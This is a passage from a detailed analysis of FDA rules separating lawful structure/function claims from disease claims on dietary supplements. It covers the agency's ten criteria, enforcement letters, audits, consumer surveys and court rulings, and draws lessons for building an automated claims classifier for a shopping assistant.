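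The rule took effect on February 7, 2000. Two days later, FDA (2000) advised manufacturers "not to make any claims related to pregnancy" on the basis of the rule, and promised a public meeting and further guidance. By then it had received five letters on the subject, three of them from medical doctors, according to *Safety Issues Associated With Dietary Supplement Use During Pregnancy* (2000), FDA's announcement of the meeting. SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FDA Backpedals on Supplements for Pregnancy Conditions* (2000) quotes Margaret Dotzel, the agency's acting policy chief, denying that this was a reversal: "We are not changing our position, we are initiating a process." The advice seemed to be nonbinding, according to California Healthline's *FDA*, a summary of newspaper reports, but another official said the agency would consider acting against firms that ignored it.

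At the March 30 meeting, Bernard Schwetz, FDA's acting deputy commissioner, said the critics all seemed to assume that structure/function claims should be low-risk and that pregnancy claims are high-risk, which he called "a concept not well articulated in DSHEA". In FDA's *Transcript of Meeting* (2000), FDA lawyer Louisa Nickerson explains that the classification matters because a drug cannot be sold until someone has shown it to be safe, while a supplement can be sold unless there is evidence that it is unsafe. Calling morning sickness a disease was therefore a way to make sellers prove safety before they advertised a remedy for it. A prospective speaker had also written to FDA that relieving symptoms can mask a disease and delay its diagnosis.

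FDA does not appear to have issued the guidance on pregnancy that it promised. Its January 2002 guide lists aging, menopause and the menstrual cycle as natural states, but not pregnancy, and does not mention morning sickness. FDA also left the wording of the regulation unchanged. Firms therefore still have a notice in which FDA allowed morning sickness claims and a later press statement in which it advised against them.

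Ordinary morning sickness is common and mild, so it was correctly classified as "not a disease" under the test. FDA could not accept the consequence because the test measures how severe the condition is, and the danger came from the product. The test did not account for harm to someone other than the user, who does not choose to take the supplement.

Reclassifying morning sickness as a disease to obtain safety tests would have been awkward, because the nausea is mild, and it would have done little about other products that pregnant women take. Gilhooley notes that FDA accepts claims about nausea associated with motion, so a pregnant woman could still buy a remedy with that label. FDA also asked the public whether supplements should carry pregnancy warnings, which would have addressed the risk more directly. If a company copies the one-half test into its policy for a shopping assistant, the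 classifier will pass "eases ordinary morning sickness". To prevent that, the company needs a separate provision for pregnancy, and it should give the lack of evidence that the product is safe for the fetus as the reason.

### Hangovers, constipation and obesity

Another dispute was over whether alcohol intoxication is a disease. In 1998 FDA listed "decreases the effects of alcohol intoxication" as a disease claim. Commenters objected that intoxication is self-induced and that people do not think of it as a disease. FDA held its position in 2000, reasoning that intoxication is a "transient disease" because it is a form of poisoning that temporarily damages brain function. FDA added that a deliberate overdose of barbiturates is also self-induced but is still a disease.

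This reasoning concerns drunkenness, and a hangover comes later, when most of the alcohol has left the body. FDA nevertheless treated hangovers as a disease in July 2020, when it sent warning letters to seven companies selling hangover remedies. A German appeals court in Frankfurt had reached a similar result under EU food law in September 2019. It held that even a slight or temporary disturbance of the body's normal state can be an illness, which is close to the definition FDA withdrew in 2000.

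A seller of a hangover remedy cannot rely on the exemption that keeps morning sickness out of the disease category, because it covers only natural states and heavy drinking is not one. Hangovers are also usually mild, pass without treatment and are common among people who have drunk too much, but those features are not enough to qualify.

FDA's 1998 proposal also treated constipation as a disease, but the final rule permits claims to relieve "occasional constipation" if the labeling makes clear that the product is not for chronic cases. FDA noted that travel or a change of diet can cause constipation, and that opinions differ on whether occasional constipation is a disease. It based its decision on what it took to be the intent of Congress. Nobody could have derived the different outcomes for constipation and drunkenness from the definition alone, so a classifier would need both as examples.

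Medical opinion on obesity has changed. When Congress wrote the modern definition of a drug in 1938, people did not generally regard obesity as a disease. According to FDA, Congress added the clause on products that affect the body's structure or function partly to reach obesity remedies that the disease clause would miss. By 2000 FDA considered obesity a disease, so the disease clause covered those remedies without any change in its wording. Doctors continued to disagree, and the American Medical Association recognized obesity as a disease only in 2013, against the advice of its own science council. In January 2025 an international commission convened by *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* proposed to reserve the term "clinical obesity" for cases in which excess fat already impairs the body, and to treat other cases as a health risk.

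FDA's definition would probably cover both groups, since it includes states of health that lead to dysfunction. For the same reason, it might cover being overweight, which raises the risk of diabetes. FDA said being overweight is not a disease, but did not explain why it differs from hypertension in this respect. Several medical associations objected that "use as part of your weight loss plan" implies a treatment for obesity. FDA allowed the phrase because people of many different weights follow such plans. It also allowed "appetite suppressant", except where the context implies use for obesity.

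## Implied claims: the ten criteria and the role of context

A seller can promote a product for a disease without naming the disease. "Relieves crushing chest pain" describes angina, and a buyer who has angina is likely to recognize it. FDA's regulation lists ten criteria for identifying such claims at 21 CFR 101.93(g)(2), and a statement that meets any one of them is a disease claim. FDA regarded nine of the ten as ways of implying an effect on a disease. The regulation also requires the agency to consider the context of each claim. One commenter suspected that FDA would use context only to condemn harmless-looking statements, but the agency answered that context can also show that a statement is not a disease claim.

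### Diseases, signs and symptoms

The first criterion covers a claim to affect a specific disease or class of diseases. FDA's 2002 guide for small firms gives the example "protective against the development of cancer". The guide gives no permitted counterpart, but FDA accepts "helps maintain cardiovascular function and a healthy circulatory system" in its January 2000 notice. To apply the criterion, a reader needs a list of diseases and their synonyms, and must judge whether the sentence claims an effect on one of them. A label that begins "According to the National Cancer Institute" mentions cancer without yet claiming an effect on it, but FDA would call it a disease claim if it continued "ingredient X protects smokers' lungs".

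The second criterion covers claims about the characteristic signs or symptoms of a disease, in technical or everyday words. FDA asks whether the condition behind the sign is a disease, and whether the sign is characteristic enough to suggest that the product is meant for that disease. "Improves absentmindedness" is acceptable if nothing around it suggests a disease, because most absentminded people do not have Alzheimer's. "Inhibits platelet aggregation" is a disease claim because it means that the product keeps platelets from clumping into blood clots, which is how some drugs prevent strokes and heart attacks.

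FDA first proposed to ask whether consumers or health professionals would recognize the sign. Commenters replied that firms might have to run surveys, and that a claim could become illegal as soon as buyers learned what it meant. FDA dropped the recognition test and referred firms to medical textbooks. This made the criterion easier to automate, because a machine can consult textbooks too. But the verdict may now depend little on what buyers understand. One commenter said that "inhibits platelet aggregation" means nothing to most consumers. FDA worried mainly that disease claims might keep sick people from proper treatment, and a phrase that hardly anyone understands is unlikely to do that.

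Textbooks do not settle every case either. In the same notice, FDA accepted a claim that ginger supports the cardiovascular system by inhibiting the synthesis of two substances "associated with platelet aggregation". One of the two is thromboxane, and aspirin prevents clots by blocking its production. FDA may have accepted the claim because it opened with general support for the cardiovascular system, but the agency gave no reason.

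The third criterion is the test described earlier for conditions associated with natural states. It permits claims about noncystic acne but not cystic acne.

### Reducing cholesterol and maintaining it

Under the second criterion, "reduces cholesterol" is a disease claim, but a label may say that a product maintains cholesterol levels that are "already in the normal range". A trade association asked during the rulemaking, "What is a healthy cholesterol level, but a lower cholesterol level?" Others said buyers want both products for the same reason, to avoid heart disease.

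FDA answered that high cholesterol is a sign of disease but normal cholesterol is not. The body needs cholesterol to build cell membranes and the sheaths around nerves, and to make steroid hormones and bile, so people have reasons besides heart health to maintain a normal level. FDA concluded that "lowers cholesterol" implies a disease "however qualified", because the public so closely associates lowering cholesterol with treating high levels. The agency rejected "promotes cholesterol clearance" for the same reason. It had proposed to allow "maintains healthy cholesterol levels" but changed its position because people often use "healthy cholesterol" to mean HDL, the kind thought to be beneficial.

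The biology is sound, but it does not explain why anyone would buy the product, since few shoppers with normal cholesterol are likely to worry about their nerve sheaths. The wording is still useful because a person with high cholesterol can see from it that the product is not meant for them, which they could not see from "maintains healthy cholesterol levels".

FDA estimated that 4.81 percent of the products with structure/function claims, or about 837 products, would need new labels. Without the cholesterol wording, the figure would have been 1.74 percent, so cholesterol accounted for nearly two-thirds of the expected relabeling.

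A claim that uses the word "maintain" can still be a disease claim. "Maintains healthy lung function" is acceptable, but "maintains healthy lungs in smokers" implies the prevention of lung disease, because it singles out people at risk. "Helps to maintain normal urine flow in men over 50 years old" is also unacceptable. Urine flow normally declines in men of that age, mostly because of an enlarged prostate, so a product that kept it steady would be treating a condition. A classifier needs this medical fact to judge the claim correctly, because nothing in the wording suggests a disease.

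### Names, ingredients, citations and pictures

The fourth criterion has five parts, most of which concern what surrounds a claim.

The first part is the product's name. FDA says a name should not contain the name of a disease, or a recognizable portion of one, and should not use words such as "cure" or "prevent". "CircuCure" fails because it contains "cure". "CarpalHealth" fails because it points to carpal tunnel syndrome, in which pressure on a nerve in the wrist causes pain and numbness. Yet "carpal" is the anatomical term for the wrist, and FDA accepts "HeartTabs" on a product that claims "to maintain healthy circulation", although "heart" is a portion of "heart disease". The most likely explanation is that most people know the word "carpal" only from the syndrome, while everyone knows the heart as an organ, a distinction that a program matching strings of letters cannot make.

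FDA says that the product name "Soothing Sleep", which contains no part of a disease's name, could still be a claim to treat insomnia, a disease, unless the labeling makes clear that the product is for something milder, such as occasional sleeplessness. Whether the name is lawful therefore depends on the rest of the labeling. Similarly, FDA might read "HeartTabs" as a heart disease claim if the label said nothing more. A classifier that receives only the name should not clear either product.

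An ingredient list can also imply a disease claim if it includes an ingredient that FDA has regulated mainly as a drug and that consumers know well as a remedy for a disease. Aspirin is the guide's clearest example. FDA expects this criterion to apply to very few dietary ingredients, since buyers usually know plant-based drugs by their brand or generic names and do not connect them with the plant.

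FDA changed its position on citations. Its 1998 proposal treated a cited title that referred to a disease use as a disease claim wherever it appeared in the labeling. The example was a vitamin E product whose labeling cited an article on antioxidant vitamins and the progression of "Coronary Artery Atherosclerosis". Manufacturers objected that this would prevent them from showing buyers the evidence that the law requires them to hold. The final rule instead considers the title's placement and prominence, so it may appear in a bibliography but not on the bottle. The article must also support the structure/function claim that the product makes.

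This last condition is harder to check than placement. If an article about heart disease supports nothing in the labeling, FDA concludes that the seller cites it only to suggest using the product for heart disease, and would treat the citation as a disease claim even if the seller blacked out the disease's name. To apply the rule, a classifier needs the page layout, all the claims made for the product, and enough of the article to tell whether it bears on them.

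FDA's two examples for the word "disease" differ only in their grammatical subject. A label may say "a good diet promotes good health and prevents the onset of disease", but not "Promotes good health and prevents the onset of disease", because the implied subject of the second is the product.

Pictures of healthy organs are acceptable, but pictures of diseased ones are not. The heart symbol is ordinarily a disease claim because people widely associate it with preventing heart disease. So is an electrocardiogram tracing, even a normal one, because the average consumer cannot tell it from an abnormal one. A classifier that processes only text will miss these visual claims.

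### Drugs and the body's defenses

The fifth and sixth criteria cover comparisons with medicine. The fifth forbids claims that a supplement belongs to a class of products intended to treat or prevent disease, such as antibiotics or vaccines. Some classes also have uses that don't involve disease, so FDA accepts "diuretic that relieves temporary water-weight gain". The sixth forbids claims that a supplement can replace a treatment for a disease or has fewer side effects than one. FDA's example is "Herbal Prozac", after the antidepressant. A seller may compare a supplement with a drug that does not treat or prevent disease. To apply either criterion, a reader has to know what the drug or class is for, and a drug dictionary supplies most of this information.

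The seventh criterion covers claims that a product adds to the effect of a treatment. FDA permits general claims of nutritional support. But a claim that a supplement helps maintain a healthy blood sugar level "when taking insulin" is a disease claim, because people who take insulin have diabetes. One commenter asked whether deleting the words about insulin would solve the problem, and FDA said that it would. FDA required cholesterol claims to refer to levels that are "already" normal, but it did not require this here for blood sugar, so a filter that extended the cholesterol rule to blood sugar would be stricter than FDA was.

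The eighth criterion concerns the body's response to disease. "Supports the immune system" is a structure/function claim, but "supports the body's antiviral capabilities" is a disease claim. FDA explained that the second claim is more specific. The immune system does more than fight infection (its white blood cells also clear away old and damaged red blood cells, for example), so a claim to support the whole system does not point to any disease. Antiviral capabilities are used only against diseases caused by viruses, such as colds and hepatitis.

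Commenters objected to this from both sides. Some wanted to forbid "supports the immune system" because a reader might take it as a claim to treat HIV. Another wanted to permit the antiviral claim, arguing that the broader one was too vague to help buyers. FDA's explanation raises the same doubt as its account of cholesterol, since hardly anyone buys an immune supplement to help clear old blood cells. But it works fairly well as a classifier rule: a claim fails if its wording limits it to the immune system's role in fighting disease. "Supports the body's ability to resist infection" does this, and so does "dietary support during the cold and flu season", which FDA also rejected.

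Under the ninth criterion, a claim about a treatment's side effect is a disease claim if the side effect is a disease. FDA permits a claim that a product replaces a nutrient that a drug depletes. It also does not object to "helps maintain intestinal flora" by itself. But it forbids "to maintain the intestinal flora in people on antibiotics", because antibiotics can kill the bacteria that limit harmful ones, and the resulting overgrowth is a disease. A reader needs some pharmacology to recognize this implied claim.

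The tenth criterion covers anything else that suggests an effect on a disease. The guide gives no examples, and a trade association complained that FDA could use this criterion against any claim. FDA replied that it would still have to show the statement implied such an effect. For a classifier, this means a text can meet none of the first nine criteria and still be a disease claim.

### Why FDA refused to list forbidden words

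Several commenters asked for a list of words, which would have been much simpler. One proposed forbidding "diagnose", "prevent", "treat", "cure" and "mitigate", the verbs in the statute, and allowing "stimulate", "maintain", "support", "regulate" and "promote". FDA objected that a seller could then discuss any disease as long as the label avoided five verbs. "Relieves arthritis pain" would be lawful because it uses none of them. Adding synonyms to the list would not be enough, because a disease claim needs no verb, as in FDA's examples "herbal Prozac" and "for cancer".

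The allowed verbs are no more reliable, because the classification depends on what the verb acts on and who the product is for. "Helps promote digestion" is a structure/function claim, but a claim that a product promotes low blood pressure is a disease claim. "Improve" often suggests that something is wrong, but FDA permits claims to improve memory if nothing implies a disease.

The statutory verbs can appear in lawful claims. Under FDA's guide, "prevent" and "treat" make a disease claim only if the context implies an effect on disease. In its notice, the agency accepted a claim for "the prevention and treatment" of nausea associated with motion.

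Suppose that a company nevertheless builds a keyword filter, which blocks any text that contains the name of a disease, the word "disease" or a form of one of the five statutory verbs. On FDA's own examples, it would perform as follows:

| Text | FDA's classification | Keyword filter |
|---|---|---|
| "For cancer" | Disease claim | Blocks, correctly |
| "Herbal Prozac" | Disease claim | Passes, wrongly |
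| "Supports the body's antiviral capabilities" | Disease claim | Passes, wrongly |
| "Maintains healthy lungs in smokers" | Disease claim | Passes, wrongly |
| "A good diet promotes good health and prevents the onset of disease" | Permitted | Blocks, wrongly |
| A claim for "the prevention and treatment" of motion-related nausea | Permitted | Blocks, wrongly |

The filter would also block the mandatory disclaimer, which contains four of the five verbs and the word "disease". A programmer could make an exception for the disclaimer and add "Prozac" and "antiviral" to the list, but no list of words can catch the claim about smokers' lungs, because only the combination of "lungs" and "smokers" implies a disease. Keywords are still useful for choosing which texts to read more closely, as long as a text without them does not count as cleared.

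### A decision procedure

The regulation sets no order for the criteria. Because meeting any one of them is enough for a disease claim, the order affects how much work it takes to reach a verdict but not the verdict itself. It makes sense to start with the checks that need only the sentence. Several of these also require medical reference works, which a machine can consult without information about the page or its readers.

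| Step | Question | Outcome | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the sentence claim that the product or an ingredient affects a named disease, other than a classical nutrient deficiency disease? | If yes, disease claim | The sentence |
| 2 | Does it present the product as a kind of drug, a substitute for a treatment, an addition to one or a remedy for its side effects? | If the drug or treatment is for a disease (or the side effect is one), disease claim. If the class also has milder uses, doubtful | The sentence and a drug reference |
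| 3 | Does it claim to change a characteristic sign of a disease, a serious or uncommon condition of a natural state, or the body's defenses against disease? | If yes, disease claim. If healthy people often have the same symptom, doubtful | The sentence and a medical reference |
| 4 | Does it claim only to maintain normal function? | If yes, provisionally permitted, unless it singles out people at risk of a disease | The sentence and a medical reference |
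| 5 | Do other statements, citations or the layout point to a disease, or make clear that a doubtful claim concerns something milder? | Either can change a doubtful or provisional verdict | The whole page |
| 6 | Would buyers connect the product's name, a symbol or a listed ingredient with a disease? | If yes, disease claim, unless the page removes the connection | The whole page and facts about what consumers know |
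| 7 | Does the whole suggest an effect on a disease in any other way? | If yes, disease claim. If no, structure/function claim | The whole page and facts about what consumers know |

A sentence can fail on its own words in any of the first four steps, but it can pass only at the last step. One commenter asked about a product called "pain free" with the claim "to support and maintain joints". The claim alone gets through the first four steps, and FDA agreed that it was an appropriate structure/function statement. But the name and claim together imply relief from joint pain, which is characteristic of arthritis, so FDA called the combination a disease claim. A classifier that checked each sentence separately would have passed the claim and might have passed the name too, since FDA allows some claims about minor pain.

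Steps 6 and 7 are the least certain because they depend on what buyers think, and FDA rarely offers evidence about that. One commenter complained that the agency had not studied whether the claims confused consumers. FDA replied that the law does not require market research, that testing every possible claim would be impractical, and that it has long experience interpreting labels. A company building a classifier lacks that experience, but it can copy FDA's decisions on names and symbols and, for new ones, ask a sample of shoppers what they think the product is for.

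### How buyers read the permitted wording

The most serious objection to the scheme is that buyers may not notice its distinctions. During the rulemaking, many commenters argued that consumers take "maintains healthy function" and "treats abnormal function" to mean the same thing. Manufacturers and some consumer groups concluded that FDA should permit both claims, while most health professional groups and drug companies concluded that it should forbid both.

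Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, showed invented labels to 4,403 American adults in two online surveys. In the first, each participant saw one of four fish oil labels and rated how likely the product was to reduce the risk of various diseases. Of those who saw "supports heart health", 62.5 percent thought the product would probably lower the risk of a heart attack, compared with 53.9 percent of those whose label made no health claim. The effect was larger among people who did not take fish oil (56.0 against 43.3 percent), and the researchers found no significant effect among those who did.

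Many people already believe that fish oil is good for the heart, so the second survey used a made-up product called Viadin H. About 40 percent of those who saw "Heart Health" or "Supports Heart Function" expected it to lower the risk of a heart attack, compared with 20 to 23 percent of those who saw "Brain Health" or "Supports Cognitive Function". About a third of the brain groups expected protection against dementia, but fewer than a fifth of the heart groups did. The wording made no difference to beliefs about cancer or osteoporosis, so it did not simply make participants expect more benefits of every kind.

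Another of the fish oil labels carried a qualified health claim, "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease", which names the disease and requires FDA's consent. Of the people shown that label, 60.3 percent expected a lower risk of heart attack, about the same as with "supports heart health". This is awkward for FDA, because a seller who uses the structure/function claim seems to get the benefit of naming the disease without needing consent.

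Assadourian and colleagues gave participants a list of diseases and asked about each, which may have prompted inferences that shoppers would not make on their own. They did not test a blunt claim such as "prevents heart attacks", which might have persuaded far more people. They also measured beliefs, whereas FDA forbids disease claims because of what buyers may do, such as giving up a prescription. Even so, the surveys make it hard to maintain that buyers take "supports heart health" to refer only to the normal working of the heart.

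European research suggests the same, though there is less of it. EU and British law separate claims about bodily functions from claims about reducing disease risk, but consumers probably do not, according to an early review cited in *Nature of the evidence base and strengths, challenges and recommendations*, a position paper from the Academy of Nutrition Sciences. *Consumer Trust and Attitudes Towards Advertisements for Dietary Supplements*, a 2026 study, reports that European advertisements often blur the difference by changing permitted phrases such as "contributes to" to "reduces" or "improves". In the United States, UT Southwestern, the Dallas medical center where Navar works, reported in 2023 that 80.3 percent of the fish oil labels with a health claim used a structure/function claim.

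FDA conceded in 2000 that some permitted structure/function claims "may imply specific disease prevention to some consumers". It defended allowing them mainly on legal grounds. Section 403(r)(6) expressly allows statements about how an ingredient maintains the body's structure or function, so FDA reasoned that Congress must have meant some maintenance claims to be lawful. FDA therefore forbids a maintenance claim only if it can be understood solely as a promise to prevent a specific disease, or if its terms or the people it addresses tie it closely to one. FDA described the criteria as a reasonable balance between informing buyers and restricting disease claims, and added that they would not satisfy everyone.

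This is a convincing interpretation of the statute, but it does not show that the line protects buyers, and the fish oil result suggests that it protects them less than FDA hoped. Anyone who builds a classifier has to separate what the statute means from how well the line protects buyers. A model trained on shoppers' answers to "Does this product prevent heart attacks?" would learn to block "supports heart health", which the law permits. For the sentence checks, the training examples should follow FDA's classifications, even where buyers see no difference.

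## What the enforcement record shows, and what a classifier can learn from it

FDA's regulation and notices contain a modest number of classified examples, but a team training a classifier usually wants thousands. FDA's letters to firms look like a good source of more. When a firm notifies FDA of a claim that sounds like a disease claim, the agency may send an objection, known in the trade as a "courtesy letter". A warning letter is more serious, because in it FDA threatens action such as seizure or an injunction. Both kinds of letter quote the wording at issue, so each seems to supply a labeled example.

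### Notices and objections

When FDA proposed its criteria in April 1998, it had received about 2,300 notices of structure/function claims and had objected to about 150 of them, or 6.5 percent. The agency later said those 150 contained "obvious disease claims". When it applied the proposed criteria to the other notices, it found at most about 60 more that might fail them.

The notices covered only part of the market. FDA staff had looked at the shelves of grocery, drug and health food stores and judged that up to 30 percent of some 75,000 supplement labels carried structure/function claims, which gave the estimate of 22,500 labels. By January 2000 the agency had about 5,200 notices, but a survey of some 3,000 products had led it to raise its estimate of how common the claims were. FDA now thought that 17,400 products carried them and that firms had sent no notice for roughly 70 percent of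 those. Some firms may have acted in good faith, because FDA statements in 1997 had suggested that certain claims needed no notice.

FDA's silence about a notice is little evidence that it accepts the claim. At first the agency acknowledged each notice with a form letter, but by the end of 1995 it lacked the resources to reply regularly. According to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, FDA official Elizabeth Yetley said reviewers had other duties that might take priority, and warned manufacturers not to treat a lack of response as approval.

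At least one firm used the system to test where the line was. *Enzymatic Therapy strategy* (The Tan Sheet, 2002) reports that Enzymatic Therapy, a Wisconsin company, submitted 1,044 claims in a year, including some it had "no serious intention of using", to learn how FDA interpreted the law. The company said FDA had cited only about 1 percent of them, although the company had received roughly 18 courtesy letters. Some wordings in FDA's files may therefore never have appeared on a bottle. The unanswered claims are even less informative, because FDA may have read and accepted them or may not have read them closely.

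An FDA objection doesn't settle the matter either. In September 1998, FDA told Bayer that the name of its One-A-Day Cold Season supplement suggested a product for the common cold. The Tan Sheet's *Bayer Keeping One-A-Day Cold Season Name Despite FDA Reservations* (1999) reports that Bayer decided to keep the name. In its 1998 proposal, FDA had assumed that firms had changed their claims after receiving objections.

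### Two audits of products on sale

The notices show only what firms chose to report. The best evidence on the labels shoppers saw comes from two audits by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services.

For *Dietary Supplement Labels* (2003), staff at the HHS Office of Inspector General examined 100 labels, mostly from shops around Boston, and held seven focus groups. Neither the consumers nor the health professionals in these groups could tell the types of claim apart. Anyone who hires people to classify training examples should therefore teach them the rule first, even if they are nurses or pharmacists. The staff also found that restrictions on wording made it hard for manufacturers to express a product's benefits clearly. Some labels suggested medicine without stating a claim, through pictures of people in lab coats and stethoscopes or, in one case, the product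 name "Prescribed Choice".

The HHS Office of Inspector General's 2012 audit, which found the disclaimer missing from 7 percent of products, covered 67 immune-support and 60 weight-loss supplements bought in five large cities and online. The products carried 378 structure/function claims, with a median of three each. The office found prohibited disease claims on 26 of the 127 products, or 20 percent. Staff could not draw a random sample because nobody has a complete list of supplements, so they chose products purposively, but without seeking out apparent violations. The 20 percent is therefore not an estimate for the whole market, but it shows that disease claims were easy to find 12 years after FDA issued its criteria.

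Most of the disease claims the auditors quoted were blatant. One label promised "a cure for every ailment", and another offered "defense against heart diseases, blood pressure, diabetes and other terrible conditions". Their examples of structure/function claims were less clear-cut. One was "maintains peak natural killer cell function", although natural killer cells are known mainly for destroying tumor cells and cells infected with viruses. FDA rejects "supports the body's antiviral capabilities" because it refers only to fighting disease, and a strict reader could reject the killer-cell claim on similar grounds. FDA might well have classified that claim differently from its own department's auditors.

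The auditors also asked FDA for the notices that firms should have sent for these products, but the agency could find them for only 21 of the 127. Staff could not search the scanned notices by keyword, the paper copies were filed by date, and the scanning was almost a year behind. In 11 of the 21 notices, the claims did not match those on the label. Even with full access to FDA's files, a researcher could not have reliably linked each notice to the label that shoppers saw.

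FDA replied that it would look for more opportunities to enforce the rules while still giving priority to disease claims, according to Citeline's *OIG Report on Supplement Claims Finds Disease Claims, Substantiation Issues*. The HHS Office of Inspector General had also recommended that FDA ask Congress for the power to review firms' evidence. It closed that recommendation in May 2017, although FDA had not carried it out.

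### Similar claims, different answers

Firms have long complained that FDA treats similar claims differently. In the trade column *The Regulatory Year in Review*, Harrison (2000) objected that FDA rejected "helps promote healthy cholesterol levels" but accepted "helps promote cholesterol levels that are already normal". Harrison doubted that consumers would see any difference, and they may not. But FDA had explained its reason in the January 2000 notice and could apply it to every cholesterol claim. A classifier can learn a fine distinction if the agency applies it consistently.

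Harrison's complaint about bone density is stronger. FDA had objected to such claims because they implied preventing or treating osteoporosis. That objection fits the criteria for "increases bone density", since low density is the characteristic sign of osteoporosis, much as high cholesterol is a sign of disease. But "maintains bone density" describes keeping a normal structure normal, and FDA permits "builds strong bones". If FDA rejected the maintenance claim when nothing else on the label suggested osteoporosis, it contradicted its own rule. The ginger claim described earlier may be another inconsistency. FDA accepted it although it mentioned platelet aggregation, but rejected "inhibits platelet aggregation" in the same notice.

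Many other apparent contradictions disappear once the date is known. FDA drew up its 1998 criteria partly by rereading its own objection letters, much as an engineer might derive a policy from past decisions. Less than two years later it changed several of the answers:

| Claim | FDA's proposal, April 1998 | FDA's final rule, January 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| "Inhibits platelet aggregation" | Permitted | Disease claim |
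| "Helps maintain a healthy cholesterol level" | Permitted | Disease claim; the label must refer to levels that are already normal |
| Relief of hot flashes | Disease claim | Permitted |
| Relief of constipation | Disease claim | Permitted if occasional |
| Calling the product a "diuretic" | Disease claim | Permitted for temporary water-weight gain |

The final rule was stricter than the proposal on the first two claims and more lenient on the other three, so no single adjustment would update the old verdicts. Anyone who uses letters from before 2000 has to check each one against the current criteria.

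Context explains other differences. According to The Tan Sheet, FDA told Tom's of Maine that it could not claim its Natural Bronchial Syrup soothes a dry throat, and the company answered that a dry throat is not a disease. The company has a point about the claim's wording, but "bronchial" in the product's name may suggest bronchitis. The type of product matters too. GAO's *Food Safety* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, compares a food and a supplement with the same structure/function claim, of which only the supplement needs the disclaimer.

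FDA also sometimes objects to statements that it doesn't consider disease claims. In a letter to American Specialty Health & Wellness, described by Pink Sheet, the agency objected to two statements for different reasons. It considered "During times of stress and infection, the body's need for B-vitamins increases" a drug claim because the sentence suggested treating or preventing infections. It considered a statement that folic acid prevents certain birth defects a health claim. FDA has authorized a health claim on that subject, so the firm could have made its point lawfully in the authorized wording. A dataset that recorded both statements only as "objected to" would lose this difference.

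Finally, the number of letters depends on what FDA looks for and how much time its staff have. Cold, allergy and immune claims drew the most objections in 1999, but fewer than in 1998, according to The Tan Sheet's *Fewer Structure/Function Claims Deemed Inappropriate By FDA In 1999*. Firms may have improved their wording, or FDA may have read fewer notices. We cannot tell which from the count alone, and neither would mean that the law on cold remedies had changed.

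### What courts have decided

Court decisions carry more authority than letters, but few classify particular wordings. In *Whitaker v. Thompson*, the saw palmetto case described earlier, the court upheld FDA's general distinction between reducing the risk of a disease and treating an existing one. Harrison had thought FDA might lose, because nothing in the Act expressly limits health claims to risk reduction.

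Two later decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, are more useful to policy writers. In *Dachauer v. NBTY* (2019), a buyer of vitamin E capsules sued over claims that they supported heart and immune health, arguing that the claims were misleading because vitamin E does not prevent heart disease. The court treated them as structure/function claims and held that federal law overrides a state-law requirement to back such claims with proof of disease prevention. The court allowed the argument that the capsules were harmful, but found the buyer's evidence too weak.

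*Greenberg v. Target* (2021) concerned biotin, a B vitamin, sold with the claim that it "helps support healthy hair and skin". The buyer argued that most people already get enough biotin from food and gain nothing from more. The court held that the seller needed evidence of what biotin does in the body, but did not have to show that the product would help the typical buyer.

Together, the two rulings support treating "supports heart health" and "helps support healthy hair and skin" as lawful types of claim, even if shoppers infer more than the literal meaning, as the survey by Assadourian and colleagues suggests many do. A company could still block such phrases to keep its assistant from prompting that inference, but it should record this as its own choice, not as a requirement of the law on disease claims.

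The outcome of a lawsuit is a poor guide to whether a claim's wording is acceptable. RAPS's *Trends and developments in dietary supplement class action lawsuits in the US* (2025), an article by two industry lawyers, compares three cases in the same federal district in California. All three concerned omega-3 supplements with heart-health claims, and the buyers in each cited research suggesting that high doses could harm the heart. The courts let the cases against Pharmavite and Nordic Naturals proceed but dismissed the one against Walmart because the buyer had not adequately alleged that the amount in that product was harmful. The outcomes differed because of what the buyers alleged about the science and the dose. Allowing a case to proceed also does not establish that the label was misleading.

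### The disclaimer and other changes in 2025 and 2026

Private lawsuits can also enforce rules that FDA does not, such as the requirement to repeat the disclaimer on every panel that bears a claim. Many companies put the disclaimer on only one panel, especially on small labels. According to RAPS, buyers' lawyers have increasingly relied on this requirement in complaints and demand letters. They argue that without a disclaimer beside the claim, shoppers may think that FDA has approved the product. A 2023 complaint against Amazon extended the argument to product pages on its website.

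FDA's December 2025 letter suspended enforcement but left the text of the regulation in place. The Council for Responsible Nutrition's May 2026 petition therefore asked FDA both to clarify the rule and to confirm that the agency's position applies retroactively and overrides private lawsuits based on the old reading. A classifier trained only on FDA's enforcement would not have learned the requirement, and a company that relied on it could still have received a demand letter.

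FDA also regulates whether an ingredient may be sold as a supplement at all. The law generally excludes a substance that was a drug before anyone sold it as a supplement, unless FDA makes an exception by regulation. On November 16, 2026, FDA (2026) proposed such an exception for N-acetylcysteine (NAC), a compound that doctors use to treat acetaminophen poisoning. The agency had never used this power before, according to *FDA proposes NAC supplement rule amid drug preclusion debate* (Stern, 2026).

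NAC matters for training data because some of the hangover remedies that drew FDA warning letters in 2020 contained it. FDA objected both to the hangover claims and to the sale of NAC as a supplement. If FDA adopts the proposal, only the first objection will still apply. A team that had marked those products as unlawful without recording why could not tell which of its examples to correct.

More changes may follow. In October 2026, Cara Welch, the head of FDA's supplement office, told Masterson that the agency was committed to modernizing its oversight (Masterson, 2026, *FDA, industry outline priorities for dietary supplement modernization*). Industry representatives asked for more consistent requirements and for enforcement that uses technology. At a legal forum in June, lawyers and regulators discussed how to work with few bright-line rules (Sherman, 2026, *No more chasing squirrels*).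 None of this has changed the line between structure/function and disease claims, which still rests on the criteria of January 2000.

### Learning from selective enforcement

FDA tends to pursue serious and obvious violations. In 2021 it announced ten warning letters to sellers of supplements for diabetes, and in November 2022 seven more to sellers of products for heart disease. This is a sensible use of a small staff, since someone who replaces insulin with an herb may die. But as a result, the letters contain many claims like "treats diabetes" and few like "maintains healthy lungs in smokers". A keyword filter would catch most claims of the first kind.

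The claims that FDA has not challenged cause a bigger problem. Engineers need examples of both lawful and unlawful texts to train a classifier, but an unchallenged claim is not necessarily lawful. In 2012 FDA did not monitor supplements in shops and did only limited monitoring online, so it had never looked at many of those claims. In machine learning, such examples are called unlabeled because nobody has recorded a verdict on them.

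If FDA never objects to a lawful claim, the chance that it objects to a given text is the product of two probabilities:

P(objection | text) = P(disease claim | text) × P(objection | disease claim, text)

The company wants to know the first factor on the right. A classifier trained on FDA's objections estimates the product of both factors, which also depends on how likely the agency is to notice a violation and act on it.

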